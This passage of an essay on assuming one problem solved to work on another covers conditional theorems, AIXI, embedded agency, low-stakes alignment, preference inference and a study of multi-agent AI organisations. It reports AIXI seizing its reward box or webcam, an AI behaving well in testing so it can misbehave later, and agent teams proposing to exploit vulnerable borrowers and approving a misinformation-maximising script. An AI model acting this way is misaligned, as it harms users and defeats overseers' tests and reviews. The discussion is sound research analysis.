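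In 1933 Max Deuring showed that if the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, which concerns only the simplest of these functions, is *false*, then the class number is at least 2 once *d* is negative enough. A result he published two years later makes the reason easier to see. If a system has class number 1, then all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function up to a height of roughly √|*d*| lie on the middle line. If there were infinitely many such systems, this would cover every height, and the Riemann hypothesis would be true. So if it is false, there are only finitely many. *Class Numbers of Quadratic Fields* reports that in 1934 Louis Mordell showed that the same falsity makes class numbers grow without limit, and that later that year Hans Heilbronn derived this from the falsity of the generalised hypothesis. Gauss was therefore right whether the generalised hypothesis is true or false.

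Nobody can use the proof to calculate the point beyond which class numbers stay large. If there is a zero off the line, that point depends on where the zero is, and nobody can locate a zero that may not exist. Mathematicians knew nine systems with class number 1, and Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there was at most one more, but they could not say how far to search for it. In 1963, while working on his doctorate, Stark showed that the discriminant of a tenth would need more than ten million digits, but this did not rule it out.

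Kurt Heegner published a proof in 1952 that there is no tenth imaginary quadratic field with class number one. Other mathematicians dismissed it because they thought it relied on an unproved conjecture of Heinrich Weber's. Harold Stark and Alan Baker each solved the problem in the 1960s. Stark says the objection to Heegner's proof was "absolutely false", because Heegner used the conjecture elsewhere in the paper but not in this proof. People can wrongly dismiss a result by attaching a condition it doesn't need, as well as overstate one by omitting a necessary condition.

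The effective version for every class number came from a much narrower assumption. Goldfeld showed in 1976 that it would follow from the existence of one explicit elliptic-curve L-function with a triple zero at 1. As with Szilárd's element, people could recognise such a function when they found it, and Benedict Gross and Don Zagier then proved that one exists.

Planners seldom work out what to do if their assumption fails, even when this would take little effort. A council that finds higher ground worth buying whether or not a dam is feasible can buy it before the engineers report. If the right choice depends on whether the dam is feasible, the council has at least learned that the report is worth waiting for.

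### Imagined helpers

Computer scientists formalize the reasoning "if we could do X, we could do Y" as a reduction. Y reduces to X if a fast method for X would yield a fast method for Y. For example, factoring a product of two different primes reduces to computing Euler's phi function, which counts the numbers below *n* that share no factor with *n*. If *n* is such a product, then *n* − phi(*n*) + 1 is the sum of the two primes. For 77, phi is 60, so the sum is 18, and the two numbers that add to 18 and multiply to 77 are 7 and 11. Miller had no fast method for either problem, but he proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that factoring any number reduces to computing phi.

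Reducing factoring to computing Euler's function phi also shows that if factoring is hard, so is computing phi. Similarly, a planner who shows that an assumed solution would settle a notoriously difficult question learns that the problem he assumed solved is at least as hard as that question.

A reduction treats problem X as if an oracle answered it. *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975) gives exact rules for such an oracle. The machine writes a binary string on a special tape and, in one step, receives only the answer to whether that string belongs to a fixed set.

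Baker and colleagues wanted to know what such helpers could reveal about P and NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that fast. Whether the two classes are equal is the central open question of the field, and they showed that the answer depends on which helper the computer has.

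Their first oracle answers any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. A computer can try every possible solution in turn, reusing the same memory, and work out the oracle's answers as it goes. The oracle can therefore directly answer every problem in NP, even when NP can use the oracle too, so P and NP are equal when both have access to it.

With the other oracle, the problem is to decide whether the oracle's set contains any string of a given length. One query is enough to check a proposed string, but there are about 10³⁰ strings of length 100, and a machine limited to a million queries can check fewer than one in 10²⁴ of them. Baker and colleagues went through all the fast machines and chose a new length for each. If the machine answered "no", they added to the set a string of that length that it had not queried, and if it answered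 "yes", they left that length empty. Every fast machine is therefore wrong for at least one length, so P and NP differ with this oracle.

So no proof can settle the original question if its steps would work equally well with any oracle attached, because it would give the wrong answer for one of these two oracles. Baker and colleagues took this as further evidence that the question is hard, and thought that studying specific, natural problems offered a better chance. Their proofs also depend on letting the machine ask the oracle about any string. They no longer work if the machine must instead read through a list of the set's members in order.

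A demonstration that a scheme works with a perfect helper may depend largely on the helper. The oracle for human values in the valley, for instance, protected the mayor only if she could describe outcomes to it correctly. Researchers who test a scheme this way would do well to check whether the conclusion still holds when they use a different helper or change what they may ask it.

### Where the comparison with planning breaks down

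A planner can copy much of this practice. Miller's readers knew exactly what he had assumed, and the theorem remained labeled as conditional. A machine with an oracle can use only the answers it gets, but a planner who assumes only that "human values are solved" has set no such limit on what the plan can use.

But arguing from both branches requires an assumption that is clearly either true or false. The Riemann hypothesis qualifies, since a single nontrivial zero off the critical line would make it false. "Alignment is solved" may be true of some systems and not others, or of this year's models and not next year's, so a planner who has covered only complete success and complete failure may have missed the most likely cases.

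Planners have the advantage of not needing proof. Rabin's test is good enough for nearly every practical purpose, and a plan that rests on a well-supported assumption can be good even if the assumption might be false. But planners do need some estimate of how likely the assumption is to fail and how bad that would be, which a conditional result alone does not provide.

The most important difference is that a mathematical hypothesis only has to be true for the results that depend on it to hold, while a solution to alignment has to be found before anyone can use it. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, Miller's primality test already gives correct answers, although nobody has proved the hypothesis.

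## Removing one difficulty to see what remains

Researchers can start work before alignment is solved by studying a relaxed problem, which is a version of the problem with a stated difficulty deliberately removed. They don't intend to rely on the difficulty being absent. They want to find out whether they could solve the problem if it were much easier. If they couldn't, whatever stopped them will probably stop them in the real problem too, so they have learned where to work.

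Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in 2015 that MIRI chose its research problems by asking what its researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance if they had enormous computers and a very simple goal. They kept the problems that they could already do useful mathematics on, that ordinary AI research probably wouldn't solve anyway, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine.

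One of Soares's precedents was chess. In an 1836 essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move has to follow from any other. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play perfectly. It would list every possible continuation to the end of the game, mark each final position as won, drawn or lost, and work backwards to find the best move. The list is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far too long for any real computer. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997.

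In *Unbounded analysis*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky describes Shannon's method as an unbounded solution, a program that would work given unlimited computing power. He thinks people who can't write even such a program are confused about the work the machine has to do. A practical solution was still 47 years away when Shannon described his method, but Poe couldn't have started on one.

The solution has to be something a programmer could write down, which guards against the vagueness that worried Armstrong. Yudkowsky imagines a theorist who writes a formal-looking paper about the "ideal goodness" of each chess move, with a Greek letter to stand for it. A programmer who tries to use the theory can write the code that displays the board and reads the player's moves, but he can't write the code that calculates goodness from it.

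### What unlimited computing power settles

The most complete unbounded solution in AI is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is an agent that acts in an unknown world and tries to collect as much reward as possible. At step *k*, it chooses its action by this formula, in which the round brackets after each operator show what it ranges over:

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ, *r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ, *r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] · Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

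The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the world, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The last sum includes only programs for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ, where *U* is a universal computer. This means that running *q* on the agent's actions *a* produces exactly these observations *o* and rewards *r*. The condition excludes any program that contradicts the past, and among the rest, shorter programs get more weight.

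The square brackets contain the total reward from the present step to the last step, *m*. Each Σ over *o* and *r* adds up what the world might send back, using the weights, and each "max" picks the best action at that step. "Arg max" returns the best action rather than the reward it leads to.

Suppose one step is left and only two programs still fit. In a 10-bit program, pulling the left lever gives a reward of 1, and in a 12-bit program, pulling the right lever does. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left lever has an expected reward of 0.8 and the right lever 0.2, and AIXI pulls the left one.

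No computer can run this calculation, but it is fully specified. Soares thinks it shows that we roughly know how to solve any reward-maximising problem by brute force. If an indestructible box displayed pictures, asked questions about them and scored the answers, he could explain how to write a program that would become very good at answering the questions. Shane Legg developed this theory with Hutter, and Soares says the founders of Google DeepMind counted Legg's thesis among four signs that it was time to work on general AI.

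The box has to be indestructible because AIXI chooses actions only by their score. If breaking the box open and fixing the score at its maximum would score highest, AIXI will do that. Yudkowsky regards AIXI as a watershed partly because it was the first design exact enough that people could say precisely how it would be misaligned.

Unlimited computing power also doesn't settle which programs count as short, because that depends on the universal computer *U*. The choice matters little for prediction, since changing *U* adds at most a fixed number of errors. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that an agent that acts has no such guarantee. They took an arbitrary rule of behaviour, such as always pulling the left lever, and built a set of starting weights that makes AIXI follow it. About 99% of the weight can go to a world that behaves normally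 while the agent obeys the rule but gives no reward ever again once it disobeys. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected reward for disobeying is then at most 0.0099, so the agent obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Experience can't correct the agent's belief, because while it obeys, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world.

Leike and Hutter also proved that *every* way of behaving is Pareto optimal across all computable worlds, meaning that no alternative does at least as well in all of them and better in one. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't favour AIXI over any other way of behaving. They still thought AIXI might serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of *U*. The method worked here as Soares intended, because it revealed a difficulty that would have been hard to notice in a practical system with many other faults.

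### An agent inside its world

AIXI is outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to Alexei, a character playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and nothing in the game can change his brain. A second character, Emmy, lives in the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same material as everything else, so she can be damaged or altered.

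AIXI can't represent Emmy's situation, even with a bigger computer. The worlds that AIXI considers are computable, but AIXI itself isn't, so no world it considers contains a copy of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if an AIXI agent meets another AIXI agent, the true environment is not among its hypotheses. Similarly, Yudkowsky says that nobody has an unbounded solution once an agent might drop an anvil on its own head.

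An agent that can reason about itself faces a stranger difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a program that must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. The program searches for a proof of what it would get in each case. It takes the five if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. With enough time to search, the program always takes the five, even though this procedure looks foolproof.

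The explanation depends on Löb's theorem. If a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". Suppose *P* is provable. The program will then find the proof and take the five, which makes the first half of *P* true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the ten, and in logic an if-then statement with a false "if" counts as true. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The program can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*, and it takes the five.

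More computing power makes this agent worse, because a shorter search might have missed the proof. The puzzle arises for agents that reason by proof, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect anyone to build a future AI that way. They take the puzzle as a sign that researchers have the wrong basic concepts for an agent that is part of its world, and think it would be bad if developers were still using those concepts when they built very capable systems.

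Researchers have made progress on parts of this while still assuming unlimited computing power. One tool they use is the reflective oracle, which dates from 2015 and is also described by Demski and Garrabrant. It answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle, and randomises its answers where a definite one would cause a paradox. An agent like AIXI can use it to include agents like itself among its hypotheses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a program can approximate such an agent ever more closely. But Wyeth and Hutter consider its dependence on unlimited computation a serious limitation, and say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

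By 2025, Wyeth and Hutter had also tested a simpler repair that most people had assumed would fail, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rule as everything else it observes. They proved that some sequences of actions prevent the agent's predictor from learning even a world that simply returns each action as the reward. But the proof relies on an adversary choosing the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose them itself. With a standard correction that makes the probabilities add up to one, the predictor learns any deterministic world, whatever the actions are.

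### A simpler goal than human values

AIXI maximises a reward signal, but the people who build an AI usually want it to achieve something in the world. To test whether such a goal is hard to specify only because human values are complicated, Yudkowsky replaced those values with about the simplest goal he could find. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on a website where he explained alignment problems, describes the task of writing a program that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible if it ran on a computer too large to physically exist. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Nobody knew how to write the program, so the complexity of human values cannot be the only obstacle.

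In Soares's version, the computer is the size of Jupiter and controls factories and laboratories. The program has to model the world, predict what would happen under different plans, and choose the plan that leads to the most diamond. AIXI can make predictions, but only of its own inputs. *Ontology identification*, a companion article, explains that the programs inside AIXI are black boxes. One of them may predict a webcam's feed perfectly because it contains an accurate model of every atom in the room, but nobody knows what format it stores the atoms in or where to look for them. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds won't work, since it could take over the webcam and show itself those pictures.

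An obvious remedy is to allow only hypotheses in a format that people can read. The article describes a hypothetical agent, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all universes of indivisible atoms, as a chemist of 1900 might have described them. Its programmers can measure diamond simply by counting the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. When the agent encounters evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, none of its hypotheses fits directly. The simplest one that still fits the evidence is a universe of indivisible atoms containing a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe around that computer, and it is hard to say what the agent would do in ours.

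A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would keep making diamond. The article calls this rebinding the goal and reports that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. Rebinding can involve new decisions about what matters. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Similarly, people who think of minds as made of parts have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of those parts.

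One reader commented on Arbital that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about. If he is right, the exercise has shown that complex values are a small part of the difficulty, but it hasn't given researchers an easier problem to work on.

A current language model can explain what diamond is to a jeweller or a physicist and discuss whether carbon-14 counts, though nobody gave it a formula for rebinding the concept. A machine can evidently acquire a concept that still applies after a change of physics. But Soares and Yudkowsky wanted an agent that acts on the concept reliably, even under strong pressure to find loopholes. A model that describes diamond correctly may still be trained to pursue something else.

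### When no single decision matters

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, removes the difficulty that a few bad decisions by an AI could do serious harm. He considers situations in which people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions and only its average behaviour over a long period matters. Such situations require, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources. If the systems start to misbehave, people can collect new data and retrain them before anything irreversible happens.

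Christiano wanted to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, a measure of how well the AI is doing that people would be happy for it to maximise. A second problem in ordinary settings is that an AI trained on a good objective may still behave badly in situations that the training never covered. When stakes are low, people can let the AI make those mistakes and learn from them.

Suppose the AI makes *T* decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one of them can change the outcome if the AI behaves well afterwards. Let *k* be the number of decisions the AI makes before what happened in one case can affect the model. Christiano wants the AI's regret, meaning how much worse it does in total than an aligned model, to be at most about ρ*k*√*T*.

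He begins with a sequence of perfectly aligned decisions and replaces them one at a time with the AI's actual decisions. Each replacement adds at most ρ to the regret, so the total could reach ρ*T* without learning. Under certain conditions, the AI improves enough through learning that the total grows only with √*T*.

The square root comes from a compromise over how strongly to react to each mistake. If a model's best settings lie at distance 1 from where it starts, and training moves the settings by at most η after each of T decisions, a standard result limits the total regret to 1/(2η) + ηT/2. This holds for convex problems, whose errors form a bowl with no false low points, in units where the bowl's slope never exceeds 1. Small steps make the first term large because the model takes a long time to reach the best settings, while large steps make the second term large because the model overreacts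 to every case. For 10,000 decisions, the best step is 0.01 and each term is 50, so the total is 100, which is √10,000, or an average of 0.01 per decision. For a million decisions, the average falls to 0.001.

Suppose a company uses an AI to answer its customers. A bad answer costs at most £10, and a mistake can affect the model only after another 100 answers. Ignoring a constant factor, the bound on regret after a million answers is £10 × 100 × 1,000, or £1 million. That is 10% of the £10 million the company would lose if every answer were as bad as possible. After 100 million answers, the bound is £10 million out of a possible £1 billion, or 1%. If the company launches a product that prompts unfamiliar questions, the AI may answer badly for a while, but the company can lose only about £1,000 before training starts to correct it.

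If one bad answer could cost the company £500 million, the same formula gives £500 trillion, which guarantees nothing. The AI might still do well on average across the other 99,999,999 answers, but the company would be bankrupt before anyone could retrain the AI.

Christiano acknowledged that he had no proof for neural networks, which are not convex. He argued that if training can't find the best settings, this should hurt an aligned model about as much as an unaligned one, and he knew of no experiments that contradicted the general picture. The argument also assumes that people can measure exactly how good each decision was. They usually can't, so finding the objective remains the main problem. He thought AI could still do harm when the stakes were low. Even in a world where every large change had to take thousands of small steps, things could get steadily worse if nobody understood what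 the steps were for.

A reader who later returned to Christiano's post thought that existing techniques had more or less solved the low-stakes problem, and with it most of the problem of finding a good objective. That is plausible for work that people can grade soon afterwards, such as answering customers, but it seems premature for questions that judges struggle with. The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were still wrong 42% of the time after reading a debate, so training on their verdicts would reward many wrong answers.

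When stakes are high, retraining comes too late, so someone has to establish beforehand that the AI will never make the disastrous decision. Christiano said that he didn't yet know how to state this part of the problem precisely. Demski and Garrabrant show how far testing can fall short. Suppose that a safe program prints only 1s, that a single 0 is a catastrophe, and that nobody can understand the code. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before they print a 0. Among programs of a given length, the longest such wait grows faster than any computable function of the length. So there is no computable formula for how many 1s a program of a given length must print before it can be trusted. This is a worst case, and most programs are not designed to deceive. But an AI that behaves well in order to get out of testing would choose when to misbehave, and its average behavior at ordinary moments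 is little evidence of what it would do then.

### Designs that only have to obey physics

Exploratory engineering reverses this approach. The engineer assumes little beyond known physics and looks for a design that would work, rather than making a generous assumption and looking for what would still fail. If a crude design would work, the technology is possible, and that design sets a minimum for what later engineers could achieve.

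JS Denain and Anson Ho describe in their Epoch AI essay how Armstrong and Sandberg took this approach to interstellar probes. Armstrong and Sandberg started with a design for a self-replicating probe published in the 1980s, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and worked through the physics. They concluded that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. The plan relies mainly on replication. If each probe builds two more and sends them on, one probe leads to more than eight billion after 33 generations, so the first launch can be small compared with the result.

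The conclusion is about what people could do, so it would hold even if nobody ever wanted to do it. It does depend on the probe, and nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from the raw materials of an unfamiliar solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg also considered biological replicators, which already exist.

The approach has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of rockets and argued that they could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. To escape the Earth, a rocket has to gain 11.2 kilometres per second. By his equation, a rocket burning hydrogen in oxygen, which allows an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres per second, must start about 12 times as heavy as it ends. A gunpowder rocket, with an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre per second, must start about 73,000 times as heavy. Tsiolkovsky could therefore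 rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel without knowing how to build the engine. Epoch AI also cites Arthur C. Clarke, whose idea of relaying radio and telephone signals through three satellites above the equator was about 19 years early. Denain and Ho admit that they picked these examples to suit their argument and that the failures might look much less impressive.

They want people to do the same for the technologies that advanced AI might invent, and to state their assumptions about AI. Suppose someone showed that a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could develop molecular nanotechnology in a few years. A billion cleverer AIs could do so as well, so nobody would need to predict how superintelligence thinks. The only public example of such an analysis they could think of is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build, which he found could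 double in size within weeks. Such estimates can be very sensitive to the details, though. If the system doubled every three weeks, it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year, but if it doubled every ten weeks, it would grow only about 37-fold.

### Whether the easy problem is the right one

The case for relaxed problems rests on the claim that if you can't do something under easy conditions, you can't do it under hard ones. In one sense this is certain, because any program that runs on an ordinary computer also runs on one the size of Jupiter. If no program could make diamond reliably on the large computer, none could on the small one. But MIRI showed only that nobody knew how to write such a program, not that none exists, and people sometimes build things they couldn't have specified. Demski and Garrabrant note that evolution produced human brains without understanding any of this.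 Soares answers that building a powerful AI without understanding it is exactly the danger. That is a good answer if the aim is confidence in the result, but it doesn't show that the attempt would fail.

The difficulty that a researcher removes may be the whole problem. Yudkowsky gives an example from his work on how an AI could safely build a successor. If the first agent has unlimited computing power, it can simulate the second exactly and check everything it would do. This solves the relaxed problem but teaches nothing, because the real question was how to trust a successor that you can't fully predict. He warns researchers to be suspicious when a paper is too easy to write. He advises them to state exactly what they simplified away and to require that the next solution work without that simplification. In this example, the next solution must not require the first agent to be larger than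 the second. He also warns against moving the difficulty into a term that nobody can calculate, such as "plus the expected effect of any damage to the agent itself".

This advice helps only when researchers notice what they lose by removing a difficulty, and sometimes that difficulty shapes every solution that could work. Limited computing power may be one such difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant defend idealised models against the complaint that nobody could run them, since the point is to understand something that practical systems share. But they concede that what makes a model impossible to run can also make it too unlike real systems. For example, AIXI is a model of learning when the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, so approximating it won't show how the embedded agent Emmy can learn when the truth is missing from hers.

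A reader of Soares's post *MIRI's Approach* complained that Soares was making the problem needlessly difficult. The reader suggested testing a hundred childlike AIs for safety early on, and keeping the safest designs as the systems become more capable. Soares agreed that extensive testing is essential, but thought it wasn't enough. He cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the program's designs did so by using the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up and amplify a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves.

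The example supports Soares's point about testing, but it also counts against his method. A simulated board is also a relaxed problem, and its designers left out the part that mattered. A theorist who leaves something out of an idealised agent is even less likely to notice, because nobody can run the agent and watch it do something unexpected.

Soares also appealed to history. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out the theory of computation before there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability a foundation that designers of practical systems still use, although none of them builds a perfect reasoner. These successes are real, but as with Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, the people who succeeded are easier to remember than those who failed. MIRI's programme has not yet had a comparable success. Yudkowsky and Soares came to feel that their past research on alignment had failed, and in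 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Wyeth and Hutter are still working on embedded agents, and think that researchers have seriously neglected the most direct way of turning AIXI into one.

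## Problems that cannot be solved separately

Anyone who assumes that X is solved in order to work on Y expects to combine the two solutions later. This works if the problems are separable, meaning each solution stays correct whatever the other turns out to be. Dividing a problem this way greatly reduces the search because, as *My decomposition of the alignment problem* explains, the degrees of freedom add up instead of multiplying. For example, a padlock with six dials has a million settings, but two padlocks with three dials have a thousand each, so a thief who can test them separately needs at most 2,000 tries.

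Suppose the second padlock changes its combination when the first one opens. The thief can still open them in order, but an accomplice who started early on the second has wasted his time. If the thief can't tell whether either combination is right until both are, he is back to a million tries. Researchers who assume a solution to X are in the accomplice's position, and they often don't know whether solving X will change the problem they are working on, or whether either solution can be tested without the other.

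### What people want and where they go wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning looks like a job that researchers could divide. One group would work out what people want, and another would study the mistakes people make in trying to get it. But behaviour alone cannot settle either question, as the chess player who loses every game illustrated. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this in general. They write

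π = *p*(*R*),

where the reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1, the planner *p* turns those values into choices, and the policy π is the resulting behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann generously suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy.

Take a man who always orders cake when the menu offers cake and salad. At least three explanations fit.

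| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Picks cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake |

If an AI saw a man eating cake and took him for a rational cake lover, it would buy him some. If it thought he always picked what he liked least, it would keep cake away from him, and if it thought he had no preferences, it would have no reason to do anything. His friends may think he wants to lose weight but has no willpower, which fits his behavior just as well. Every reward function fits his behavior if the observer is free to choose the planner, which is the process that turns his preferences into actions.

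The AI can't avoid this problem by being cautious. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide which dish to serve. If the man values one dish at 1 and the other at −1, the AI's expected reward is 0, when the better dish would have given it 1. Its regret is therefore 1, half the worst possible regret of 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that whatever the AI does, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

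Preferring the simplest explanation of the data, as scientists usually do, makes things worse here. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the man's behaviour is a million bits long. A planner and reward function together can't be much shorter than that, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour. Each explanation in the table adds only a few lines to that program, perhaps 100 bits. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each of his biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details took 10,000 bits, a rule that halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, as AIXI's does, would favour the absurd explanations in the table by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁰⁰.

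We cannot even use simplicity to tell what the man wants from what he most wants to avoid. If we reverse the sign of any realistic planner and its rewards, we get the same behaviour from a program that is barely longer.

Part of this argument is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are among the shortest in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They can't prove that realistic ones are longer, because formally defining "realistic" would probably solve the problem already. Their evidence is that people's judgements about rationality contain a lot of arbitrary detail. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about which choices in a famous gambling puzzle are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Someone could design a language in which the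 right explanation is the shortest, but they would first have to know the right explanation.

One objection is that people work out what others want all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and compare their result to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be the case from what is the case without a further premise. Shah has suggested that people understand one another because each of them models others as planning much as they do, and that a machine could do the same. He doubts that this would yield a goal that an AI could safely pursue for centuries, because people who understand each other well still disagree about how the future should go.

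Later theorems about what behaviour can reveal are more encouraging, but they assume a planner. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them act in sufficiently different environments, provided the person chooses better options more often and with a known amount of randomness. In a simple version, the odds of choosing cake over salad are *e* raised to the difference in reward, so a man who chooses cake 73% of the time values it 1 unit more than salad. But a man who values cake 1 unit *less* than salad, and favours worse options to the same degree, would also choose cake 73% of the time. The theorem is useful if people are roughly rational, but it assumes that the question about errors has already been settled. Armstrong and Mindermann saw promise in a compromise, in which a program starts by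 assuming that people are nearly rational and adjusts that assumption to fit the data.

Whether Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises depends on what the AI is supposed to be aligned to. Kenton and colleagues list Gabriel's candidates, which include people's instructions, their revealed preferences, their well-being and the values of their society. Revealed preferences are whatever people actually choose, so an engineer who aims at them can take the choice of cake at face value, while one who aims at well-being needs a theory of error. This supports Gabriel's doubt about separating the two jobs.

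### Solving only one of two problems

Economists have shown exactly how solving one problem can do harm while others remain unsolved. *The General Theory of Second Best*, published by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster in 1956, showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best it can do. An economy that meets more of the conditions is also not necessarily better than one that meets fewer.

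Suppose a single firm makes a product that pollutes a river. It can sell *Q* units at a price of 100 − *Q*. Each unit costs the firm 20 to make and does 40 of damage to people downstream. An extra unit brings in only 100 − 2*Q*, since the firm must lower the price of all the others to sell it. The firm therefore stops when 100 − 2*Q* = 20, at 40 units. For society, a unit is worth making as long as somebody would pay more than its full cost of 60. Setting 100 − *Q* equal to 60 also gives 40 units. Buyers value those 40 units at 3,200. After subtracting 800 for production and 1,600 for damage, society is 800 better off.

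Now a regulator solves the monopoly problem by letting in competitors. The price falls to 20 and output doubles to 80 units. Buyers value these at 4,800, but they cost 1,600 to make and do 3,200 of damage, so the benefit falls to zero. Solving only the pollution problem would also have done harm. With a tax of 40 on each unit, the monopolist would cut output to 20 units, and the benefit would fall to 600. With both competition and the tax, output returns to 40 units and the benefit to 800.

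In this example, the monopolist happens to restrict output by exactly the right amount. If each unit caused less than 20 in damage, competition would be an improvement even without a tax. So the theory does not justify leaving every problem alone until all of them can be solved. But the regulator has to know roughly how bad the pollution is before she can tell whether competition will help.

An AI that pursues a flawed goal badly resembles the polluting monopolist in some ways. A news feed that learned to collect clicks may still show readers many things they are glad to have read if it is not very good at collecting them. Engineers who improve it without correcting the goal may leave readers worse off. The same can happen when a program infers people's values from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with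 high confidence. A less confident AI might have asked people before acting.

It is therefore not enough for a researcher to show that Y would be valuable once X is solved. Someone may solve Y years before anybody solves X, and other people will use the solution in the meantime.

### Good agents in a bad organisation

Parts that work separately may not work together. For example, a model that behaves well by itself might not be safe to use in a company staffed by copies of it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams of agents that used the same model.

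Ten of the twelve tasks were for an AI consultancy. Each task was based on conduct that a US federal agency had punished. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months, and its data showed that it made the most money from poorer and minority customers who refinanced or paid late. Agents with jobs such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another and produced a proposal. The single agent had to imagine a discussion between people in the same jobs before writing its own proposal. In the other two tasks, a manager and several programmers built software. One task was to recommend news articles from a collection in which the false ones attracted more readers, and the other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

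An AI judge scored each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 for business value, and separately for how well it followed the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The organisations did better on business value. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the organisations on following the constitution. The single agents also refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect score on this measure, but the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals.

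In response to the bank, a single agent declined to target vulnerable customers and proposed a fair-lending scheme, which scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation recommended looking for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000, which scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main causes. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and an agent that was only projecting revenue did not consider whom the loans would hurt. Agents that did object often had no effect, because the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The programmers had to approve each other's work, but this didn't help much. In one run, an agent wrote a script that maximised misinformation and sent it to a colleague for review. The colleague approved the script, even though it had written a more balanced program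 itself.

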